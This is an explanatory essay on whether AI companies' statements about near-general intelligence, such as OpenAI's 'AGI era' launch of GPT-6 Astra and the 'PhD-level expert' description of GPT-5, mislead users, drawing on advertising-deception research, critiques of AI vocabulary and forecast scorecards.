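# Do AI companies' claims about near-general intelligence mislead users about what the systems can and cannot do?

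## What do AI companies say their systems can do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as humans across most mental tasks, but it has no agreed definition or test. Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal, and since 2023 people at these companies have described it as close, or already here, often while launching a product for the public. Many people therefore hear a chatbot described as near-human, or as an expert on any subject, before they have used it enough to learn where it fails. Critics say such descriptions mislead. In September 2026, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized the hype around a new model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on these grounds. She said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the talk had jumped "far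 too quickly" from results on particular tests to a new era.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and possibly to this model. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition.

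Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the journalist Frederic Lardinois, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI would have changed the two companies' rights. With that clause gone, an OpenAI executive could use the word loosely without legal consequences between the two companies. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Android Authority, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI, while its president thinks "we're there".

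But shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*. On the Monday after the launch, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Fox Business). It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He had supported the first by pointing to the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

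Little of Brockman's hedging reached the headlines. Siegler predicted on launch day that every headline would be the "AGI era" line, and he was nearly right, since Axios, Information Age and VentureBeat all used it. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), had no hedge. Someone who read only the headlines would not have learned that OpenAI had stopped short of saying AGI had arrived, or that its president had left that judgment to users.

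In its own launch text, OpenAI is more careful about AGI but less careful in its other claims. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the announcement on OpenAI's developer forum, opens with "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you. Fast." It mentions AGI once, describing the phased release as "helping ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". This is OpenAI's standard mission language, and it does not assert that Astra is AGI. Still, it seems to imply that the two are related, because it is otherwise hard to see how releasing Astra would spread the benefits of AGI.

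### Some basic terms

Astra and the models behind Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are large language models, meaning systems trained to predict text. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser gives one explanation of why this narrow-sounding task produces broad abilities. To predict the next word of any passage, a model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. The same training can also lead a model to produce fluent text on subjects where its information is poor. When a model presents false or invented content as fact, people in the field call this a hallucination.

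An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software or the web. OpenAI markets Astra largely on this ability. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes a model that uses browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, and produces the finished document where older chatbots would have explained how to write it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark that tests computer use, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a score measures performance on those tasks, and people disagree about how well it predicts performance on other tasks. Brockman emphasized Astra's result on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which uses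 the benchmark to compare AI with human performance, called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test covers one part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because of the "general" in the name.

### AGI before the companies took it up

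The term "AGI" began as a complaint by researchers about their own field. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, much of AI research went into mastering single tasks, and the showpiece was Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term was an attempt to return to the field's original aim of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Ben Goertzel, one of its proponents, told Musser that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines in those years was considered "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time but outside this group, took the label as a put-down because it implied that everyone with a more limited project was wasting their time.

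The definition of general intelligence has narrowed since then. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, the "coffee test", asked a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. Machines remained bad at handling objects, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions then dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's opening line for Astra matches this last definition almost word for word.

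A second confusion is over how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that reading, AGI arrived with the language models, as he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay. Agüera y Arcas thinks many people who now use the term mean either superintelligence (intelligence well beyond the human level) or consciousness. Other veterans of the field use different standards. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, for example, says a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet first.

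In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed classifying AI systems as narrow or general and grading them on six levels: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. They rated ChatGPT and Gemini "emerging AGI", the lowest level above no AI, meaning that the systems matched or slightly outperformed an unskilled person across many kinds of mental work. Anyone using the scheme has to state both how well a system performs and how broad its abilities are. But the scheme doesn't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must handle to count as general, so two people could apply it honestly and disagree.

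OpenAI has defined AGI in two ways. In its charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere the company has written of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The charter definition is demanding, and one could imagine checking it by listing the kinds of paid work and counting those a system does better than people and without supervision. But a system could meet it and still fail at a large minority of jobs, and at anything nobody pays for. Johnson objects that it privileges economic output over care, ethical judgement and social knowledge, and asks why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence at all.

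She objects to the looser wording because nobody can measure it. "Which humans? Smarter at what?" she asks, and under what conditions, with what tools? The wording also matters to somebody deciding whether to trust an answer. "Generally smarter than humans" sounds like a reason to defer to the system, while "most economically valuable work" describes the economy, and a user might reasonably conclude nothing from it about a question on a tax form.

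### The claims from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft, then OpenAI's main backer, wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI". GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the phrase matters mostly because it marks when a company's researchers applied the term to a system the public could try. In May 2024 OpenAI confirmed that it was training a successor, which it said would bring the "next level of capabilities" on the "path to AGI". Altman was meanwhile playing down the idea. He said in an interview that year that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. Late in 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, contrasted that remark with OpenAI's earlier promise that AGI could "elevate humanity".

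The claims then grew more confident. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. When he presented GPT-5 in August, he said that talking to GPT-3 had been like talking to a high school student, and GPT-4 like a college student. He called GPT-5 "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*). Because people learn simpler material first, somebody with a doctorate can nearly always do what a high school student can, and a listener would naturally expect the same of the model.

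At about the time of that launch, CNBC asked Altman about GPT-5 and AGI. He said AGI was "not a super useful term" because, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025), rapid progress had made the concept harder to define. Fortune (2025) took the remark as part of a general retreat that summer. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in April that AGI was three to five years away, but was now urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. David Sacks, the US government's AI czar, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng both called AGI overhyped. However, the retreat was only from the word, since in the same month as Altman's remark OpenAI was telling the public that people could consult an expert in any field, which is a larger promise to most users.

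Over the following year, Altman made statements about AGI that are hard to reconcile. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he described "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence" as a single goal. On another podcast, covered by Windows Central, he suggested that AGI might already have passed unnoticed and said of the term that "we never defined that", although OpenAI's charter does define it. In a Forbes profile that also predates Astra, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine that he had meant this "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports both remarks. By the summer of 2026 he was describing AGI as very close and GPT-5.6 as near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*,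 a Chinese summary of a podcast interview. He then called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", and Brockman referred to the "AGI era" straight afterwards.

On a charitable reading, AGI is a fuzzy region that a technology passes through gradually, and a person inside it might well say "close", "basically there" and "badly defined" in the same year and mean all three. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the Astra briefing before he said anything else about it. But if nobody can say where the region begins, listeners can learn little from the announcement "we are now in the AGI era" beyond how the speaker feels about progress, and they can't tell from it which tasks they can safely hand over.

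### Four kinds of claim

The statements above differ in what would make them false and in what a user could do with them.

Huang's post states outright that AGI has arrived, and Brockman says he personally believes it has. Whether they are right depends almost entirely on how AGI is defined, and neither man tied his statement to a definition. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI has existed since the early language models, which implies nothing about whether any given answer is right. By the charter's definition, the claim would need evidence from across the labour market. The ability Brockman singled out at the briefing was much more specific. He said Astra can fill out forms and get through spreadsheets and web pages, often at superhuman speed.

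The claim that AGI is near is a forecast. So are Altman's statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and Schmidt's prediction that it was three to five years away. Taken literally, a forecast doesn't describe a product on sale, and nobody can refute it until its date has passed, if it has one. It comes closer to describing a product when the speaker names a model, as Altman did when he placed GPT-5.6 near the AGI threshold.

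"The product is an expert on everything" is a claim about something people can use today, and it is addressed to them, as in any area *you* need or anything *you* can do. It is also the easiest of the four to test, because it has no exceptions. A single field in which GPT-5 falls clearly short of a specialist would refute Altman's sentence as he spoke it. "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" is an equally broad claim about actions rather than knowledge. Altman's sentence is harder to defend as a slogan that everybody recognises, because it had the form of a factual comparison and included the word "legitimate".

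Companies also claim that their products can do specific tasks. OpenAI says Astra can lay out a printed circuit board in the design program KiCad, build a 3D city scene in the game engine Unity, and draft a tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages. Anyone with the software and some knowledge of the subject can check these claims. But the wording doesn't specify how often Astra succeeds, since "can" is true after one success. Fried noted on launch day that it remained to be seen how well Astra would handle such tasks in real use without critical errors.

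Many claims about named tasks are comparisons as well. Altman posted that Astra was "the best model in the world" for computer use, coding, science and other work, as Tech2 reported. OpenAI's launch page quotes Jane Street, a trading firm, as saying that the model's code needs less reworking before it is fit for use. The best model may still fall short of what a task requires, and code that needs less reworking may still need some. In launch materials quoted in 9to5Google's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world's most intelligent and aligned model'*, OpenAI also tells customers that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". This comparison bears directly on how closely people should watch the system, but the sentence gives no baseline level of confidence.

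In practice, companies make these kinds of claims together. OpenAI's page also includes a testimonial from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey lists particular things Astra does with legal documents, then sums them up by saying it works "the way a discerning lawyer does". Comparing Astra to a lawyer suggests that it will do equally well on tasks Harvey didn't list.

### Other companies and other words

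OpenAI has made most of the best-known claims, but its competitors have made similarly large ones. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk told viewers that it was better than PhD level on academic questions in every subject, without exception. His claim was a little narrower than the one Altman made for GPT-5 a month later, because Musk specified academic questions while Altman said "any area you need". At Google, Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived years ago. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, dismissed talk of "PhD intelligences" as nonsense at a conference in September 2025, though he granted that models do reach that level on some tasks.

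Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI". His term is hardly more modest, since he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which he thought could arrive as early as 2026. But his definition is detailed enough for readers to compare with what later systems can do. He was also describing a future system, unlike Altman and Musk, who were describing products they had just put on sale.

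In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named "personal superintelligence" as Meta's goal. Siegler's column *The Endless Rebranding of AI* traces the change in vocabulary from "AI" to "AGI" to "superintelligence", and now to brands trying to establish "granular superintelligence". AGI researchers in the 1990s considered superintelligence the stage after AGI. A company that drops "AGI" because nobody can define it and adopts "superintelligence" instead is promising more with a term that is no easier to define.

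Mitchell thinks such choices affect how people think about the systems, and she points to a much older one, the choice of a name for the field. At the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop where the field began, some of the scientists wanted to call their work "artificial intelligence" and others preferred "complex information processing".

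## When is a capability claim misleading?

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and funding to the Dartmouth workshop, according to LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. A name isn't a claim, so it can't be false, but people who hear it may still form definite and mistaken expectations of a machine.

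The simplest case is a false claim. If a company announced a test score that its model had not achieved, the announcement would be false however people interpreted it. It would be a lie only if the speaker didn't believe it, since nearly all the definitions of lying collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* require insincerity. So Sam Altman could have been wrong about GPT-5 without lying.

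The philosophy paper *Lying vs misleading* describes misleading speech as speech that is true but leaves people believing something false, so a true statement can also mislead. *Identifying Misleading Advertising* (Russo, Metcalf and Stephens, 1981) gives the example of a commercial for an imaginary cold remedy: "Get through a whole winter without colds. Take Eradicold pills as directed." Neither sentence asserts that the pills prevent colds, but almost any listener would conclude that they do. Claims about what an AI system "can" do can mislead in a similar way, because a single success is enough to make them true but listeners expect more than that.

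Other claims, such as "we are now in the AGI era", are too vague to be false. The law often excuses them as puffery, meaning praise too vague to count as a factual claim, but they can still leave someone with a precise and mistaken belief.

A sincere forecast can turn out wrong without having misled anyone, as when a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry. A forecast is misleading if the speaker expresses more confidence than the evidence supports, or if listeners take it as a description of something they can already use. Listeners can easily make that mistake when an executive predicts AGI while launching a chatbot.

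### A test in four steps

It is hard to settle these cases by studying the wording alone. Russo and colleagues argued that advertising researchers should stop comparing claims with facts and compare consumers' beliefs with facts, since a false claim that nobody believes does no harm and a true one may do a good deal. Applied to AI, and extended to what people do with their beliefs, this gives a test with four steps:

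1. A company or its leaders make a claim about what a system can do.
2. Users form a belief from the claim.
3. The belief departs from how the system actually performs.
4. The departure affects what users do.

The link between claim and belief is easy to assume but the hardest to show. Russo and colleagues tested ten magazine advertisements from the 1970s on 82 people in the Chicago area. A Dole advertisement put a banana at about 85 calories, but a medium-sized one has 101. Of the people who read the advertisement, 92% underestimated the calories, compared with 44% of those who had not read it, so the advertisement plainly caused some of the error.

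An advertisement for Carlton cigarettes is a harder case. It claimed, truthfully, that Carlton had the least tar, but the rival brands it listed were not the closest ones. Among its readers, 92% wrongly believed that the runner-up had more than one milligram of tar, but so did 94% of people who had never seen the advertisement, so it had not added to the false belief. When the researchers replaced the list with one showing the six closest rivals, only 40% of readers held that belief. They called this "exploitive" misleadingness, in which an advertiser uses a false belief that people already hold. One could object that the corrected version taught people something Carlton had no duty to teach. This objection is weaker when the correction only removes a word. Deleting "wholesome" from a granola bar advertisement cut the share of readers who overrated the bar's nutrition from 82% to 56%, but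 each group had only 16 or 17 people, so this is weak evidence.

The distinction matters for AI because most people had ideas about intelligent machines long before they used a chatbot. An experiment might find that a company's claim doesn't change those ideas, but the company might still be profiting from them.

Careful attention doesn't always protect people either. Johar found in *Consumer Involvement and Deception* that consumers who engaged closely with an advertisement were likely to draw invalid conclusions from incomplete comparisons, presumably because they supplied the missing half. Claims with inconspicuous qualifications misled less engaged consumers instead. OpenAI's promise of "greater confidence in Astra's judgment" is an incomplete comparison.

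A speaker should answer for only some of the false inferences people draw from a claim. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, does not hold an advertiser responsible for the few people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A false inference is stronger evidence that a claim is misleading when many ordinary users would draw it.

Performance has to mean how well the version people have does the kind of task they bring to it. People can also expect too little of a system. Russo and colleagues set such errors aside, arguing that a seller has every reason to correct them. Some false beliefs never matter, such as when a person wrongly thinks a chatbot is an authority on Icelandic sagas but never asks it about them.

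### "Ph.D-level expert in anything"

Altman's description of GPT-5 is a useful example because it was widely reported and its wording varied. The Associated Press' *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update* (2025) reports that he introduced the model at its launch with "It's like talking to an expert" and spoke mostly about its usefulness to the 700 million people he said used ChatGPT each week. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that he had said in an earlier briefing that GPT-5 "really feels like talking to an expert in any topic". OpenAI also compared using the model to chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence", which Leach (2026) quotes in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* as an example of marketing to individuals.

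Altman's "like" and "feels like" can be defended as literally reporting an impression, since a conversation can feel expert even when its content is wrong. But at the launch he also said "legitimate", a word people add to rule out mere resemblance. A listener could reasonably draw at least four conclusions from the sentence, and its wording supports some much better than others.

The listener may conclude that the model gets simple things right. Altman did not say this, but his comparison of earlier models to high school and college students encouraged the inference. One could test it by asking the model many easy questions in everyday wording and comparing its error rate with that of people who hold doctorates. In 2024 Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* described puzzles of roughly this kind for an earlier OpenAI model, o1. The model correctly answered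 that 100 pennies are worth more than three quarters and that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. It did much better than its rivals but still failed a few problems. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was still describing systems that could win gold in mathematics but miss easy sums, according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*.

Users may also naturally conclude that the model knows when it is unsure. People trust a family doctor partly because she will send them to a specialist when a problem is beyond her expertise. Altman's wording doesn't support this expectation, and "in anything" works against it, because an expert in every subject would never need to refer anyone elsewhere. Researchers can test whether a model knows when it is unsure by having it state its confidence in its answers to many questions. Answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right about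 90% of the time. Researchers can also include questions that have no answer and count how often the model points this out. OpenAI said at the time that it had trained GPT-5 to be more honest. That statement may have strengthened users' expectation, though it didn't specify how honest the model was.

Altman came close to saying that the model is equally good in every field. Supporting that claim requires comparing the model with specialists in each field, because an average can hide large differences. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 beat experts with doctorates, recruited by the company, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. But on single attempts, o1 answered 92.8% of the physics questions correctly, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. Newer models do better, but anyone who heard only that o1 had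 beaten the experts overall would have had no reason to trust it less on chemistry than on physics.

Finally, a doctorate is a research degree, so some listeners will conclude that the model can do a researcher's job. The wording gives little support for that conclusion, since talking to an expert "on demand" describes a consultation. Exam questions can't test it, because whoever wrote them already knew the answers. A fair test would give the model and some qualified researchers the same open-ended projects and have specialists judge the results without knowing who produced which. Hassabis had research ability in mind when he dismissed talk of "PhD intelligences" in 2025. Futurism reported him as saying that systems at the time could not spot a pattern in one subject and apply it to another the way great scientists do.

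OpenAI drew these distinctions itself when it announced o1, cautioning that the results did not show the model to be "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a person with a doctorate should be able to solve. Eleven months later, Altman claimed that GPT-5 had expertise in anything. GPT-5 was a better model and may have deserved a stronger description, but the earlier caution was about what this kind of test can establish, so it still applies when a model scores higher.

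Readers could draw several conclusions from Altman's claim, and its wording supports some better than others. To find out whether it misled anyone, researchers could borrow the design of the cigarette study. One group would read Altman's sentence, a second would read that GPT-5 had outscored people with doctorates on a set of science questions, and a third would read nothing. All three groups would then estimate how often the model gets various questions wrong. The researchers would compare these estimates with the model's real error rates and record whether people checked its answers.

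### Words with two meanings

Critics of the industry explain how such claims work in several ways. LaCroix and colleagues focus on vocabulary. Many words have several related meanings, a usually harmless property that linguists call polysemy. LaCroix and colleagues call it "strategic" when a word has an everyday meaning that impresses the public and a narrow technical meaning that the speaker can fall back on if challenged. They call this practice "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight".

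One of the critics' main examples is the word "reasoning". In the research that popularised the term for language models, it meant producing intermediate text before giving a final answer. The researchers left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", but their paper's title says that the method "elicits reasoning". Another example is "agent". For an engineer, an AI agent may be a loop that generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until a stopping condition is met. Google publicly describes agents as systems that "show reasoning, planning, and memory" and have some autonomy to make decisions. The complaint dates back at least to the 1970s, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they call such a part G0034 and see whether they could still convince anybody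 that it understood something.

LaCroix and colleagues use "strategic" to mean that the effect of these words is foreseeable and that institutions reward it, even if each speaker is sincere. They still hold researchers responsible, and they don't think scare quotes or a footnote are enough to meet that responsibility, because the public will predictably hear the everyday meaning.

This account explains convincingly how a claim produces a belief, but it is weaker on whether the belief is wrong. The paper treats a description of the mechanism as if it settled what the systems can do, but a loop that calls a language model might finish a day's work or fail at the first step, and only testing will show which. A user who hears "reasoning" may be right to expect a correct solution to a long problem, but may be wrong to suppose that the steps on the screen show how the model reached its answer.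 The user may also be wrong to suppose that an "agent" can take responsibility for what it does. "Hallucination" fits the theory less neatly, because its everyday meaning is unflattering. Leach instead objects that the word makes false output sound like a rare fluke, when this kind of system produces it in normal operation.

### Promises that nobody can check yet

Other critics look at promises about the future. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) observes that ordinary hype is short-lived. It attaches to a product or a breakthrough, and disappointment often follows. "Deep hype" is the promise that civilisation will be transformed at some undefined point in the future, so almost nothing in the present can count against it, and it can keep attracting investment and attention for years. AGI suits deep hype well because many questions about it are open,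 including what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money.

Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that the predicted dates often shift with funding cycles and competition, but his examples don't show much drift. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028, and in June 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. People will also be able to check those dates fairly soon. The vague definition of AGI is a more serious problem, because no one can test a prediction if the company can decide what counts as AGI when the date arrives.

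A promise about 2030 doesn't in itself give anyone a false belief about the chatbot they are using today. But the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described in 2025 how companies hold up ChatGPT as proof that much larger advances are near, then use those expected advances to excuse ChatGPT's faults, because AGI is by definition supposed to leave such faults behind. A user who accepts both claims will see each error as temporary and may be slower to learn which errors keep coming back. The institute also complained that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", which the industry invokes to justify whatever it needs, from data centres to light regulation. To show that researchers were less confident than companies, it cited a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. That survey dates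 from early 2025, and many models have been released since. The question was also about the route to AGI, not the usefulness of existing products.

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call "AGI" a "vague signifier" meant to evoke awesome power, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. They note that people tend to define AGI in ways that suit themselves. In a leaked agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender's main argument is that belief in AGI leads people to take a program's skill at predicting words as evidence that computers can do quite different things, such as relieve homelessness or cure every disease. Users make a smaller inference of the same kind when they trust a chatbot's medical advice because it wrote a good letter.

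The warning that skill at one task may not carry over to another is sound, but the premise that these systems do only one thing, predict words, is disputed. A system that translates, writes software and summarises contracts does several things in the ordinary sense, even if it does them all by predicting words. Whether skill at one of these tasks carries over to another should be tested case by case, and describing them all as word prediction doesn't settle the question.

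### Warnings, motives and sincerity

Some critics extend the charge to companies' warnings of catastrophe. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, paraphrased the industry's message as "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it" in an interview for *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025). Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Such warnings could work as advertisements, because people may assume that a system that might endanger humanity can also handle ordinary tasks, such as managing a spreadsheet. That does not follow, because a system could be dangerous in some respects and unreliable in most others.

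But the charge is difficult to test. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that when companies promise great benefits, people suspect hype, and when they warn of great dangers, people suspect hypocrisy or marketing through fear. If promises and warnings both count as marketing, an honest company and a cynical one will look the same. Axios also reports that insiders, who work with models the public hasn't seen, regard the stakes as entirely real and spend evenings and weekends discussing with friends whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. The forum post *AGI Hype*, which is hostile to the industry's messaging, concedes that outsiders can analyse incentives but cannot produce evidence of intentions. A commenter there added that AGI is no less likely just because dishonest people have reasons to predict it.

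Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University gave Barfield a more ordinary explanation of why companies are more optimistic than universities. People who expect a great deal from current methods are more likely to work for the companies developing them. On this account, the insiders are not acting in bad faith, but their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than it looks. He also argued that early warning is worth having even if the timing is wrong, because people would make some plans if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030. That is a good reason for governments to prepare, but not a reason for anyone to rely on this year's chatbots.

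The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport thinks people should disregard almost everything AI companies claim until somebody independent has checked it. He was writing about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which the press had covered as a catastrophe, and he thought some early outside tests suggested it was a modest upgrade (Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*). His rule protects people from exaggeration, but it would also make them slower to notice a real change, particularly one that insiders can see first.

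We judge a speaker less harshly if he believes what he says, and we may give his forecasts more weight if he has also seen unreleased models. But users can end up with the same false belief whether or not he is sincere. Someone who leaves an error in her tax return because she trusted an AI system described as an "expert" owes the same penalty whether the person who described it that way was lying or carried away. Sincere speakers may even mislead more people, because they are more convincing. Insiders may also be enthusiastic about a model in the laboratory, while their listeners think they mean the one on their phones.

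### Claims meant for somebody else

Many capability claims are addressed to people other than users. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!", which outsiders learned about from the press. Altman made his 2023 warnings about the technology to a US Senate subcommittee, and the press reported them around the world. Leach studied that hearing and five others in the same series, with 21 witnesses in all, and found that the technology industry was heavily over-represented among those explaining AI to the senators.

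Capability claims are often aimed at investors. OpenAI was trying to raise huge sums when it launched GPT-5, and the forum post *Against credulous AI hype* interprets Anthropic's claims about an unreleased model as publicity ahead of its sale of shares. Professional investors may know how to discount such claims. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, venture capitalists openly encourage founders to overpromise. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a similar convention in business, where two hardened negotiators can each say "that is the highest I can go" without lying, because both know that neither is vouching for its truth. People who read the same capability claim in a headline, and then ask the chatbot about a rash or a lease, have not been told about any such convention.

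## Do the claims match what the systems can do?

An executive who calls a chatbot an expert misleads users only if it answers their questions, such as what a rash might be or what a lease allows, less well than they come to believe. The companies have a much stronger case in late 2026 than they had when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. But the systems have improved far more at some tasks than at others, and a single description of their ability doesn't show the difference.

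### The case that they do

In ARC-AGI-3, the test Brockman emphasized at the Astra launch, a system plays turn-based games without instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. Astra needed fewer actions than that on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing more trial and error than people, even on games they could solve. By November, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 was at 100% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, and models from Google and Anthropic were above 97%.

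The results in mathematics are more impressive. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Astra also contributed to a new proof about prime numbers. Mathematicians knew that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that number to 240. The new proof lowers it to 186.

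In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The result still awaits formal validation, which he says could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentioned a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof came via Claude and was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed in December 2024, their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054.

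In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and concluded that nearly everybody had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd thinks anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

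His own forecast for FrontierMath was much too low. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score at the end of 2026 would be 32%, which was higher than most forecasters expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Two other scorecards look less favourable to the companies, though they conflict with Todd's less than they seem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for that year was roughly right on most tests. On FrontierMath, for example, forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were far too low only on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. But the big jump on FrontierMath came in 2026, after the period Epoch AI examined. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September and counted four as missed, including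 Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish anybody's accuracy. The site also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd would call it slightly optimistic.

Both ways of scoring are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A forecast that is a year early is accurate enough for a government planning for 2030, but not for someone who relies on it to decide when to hand her accounts to an AI agent.

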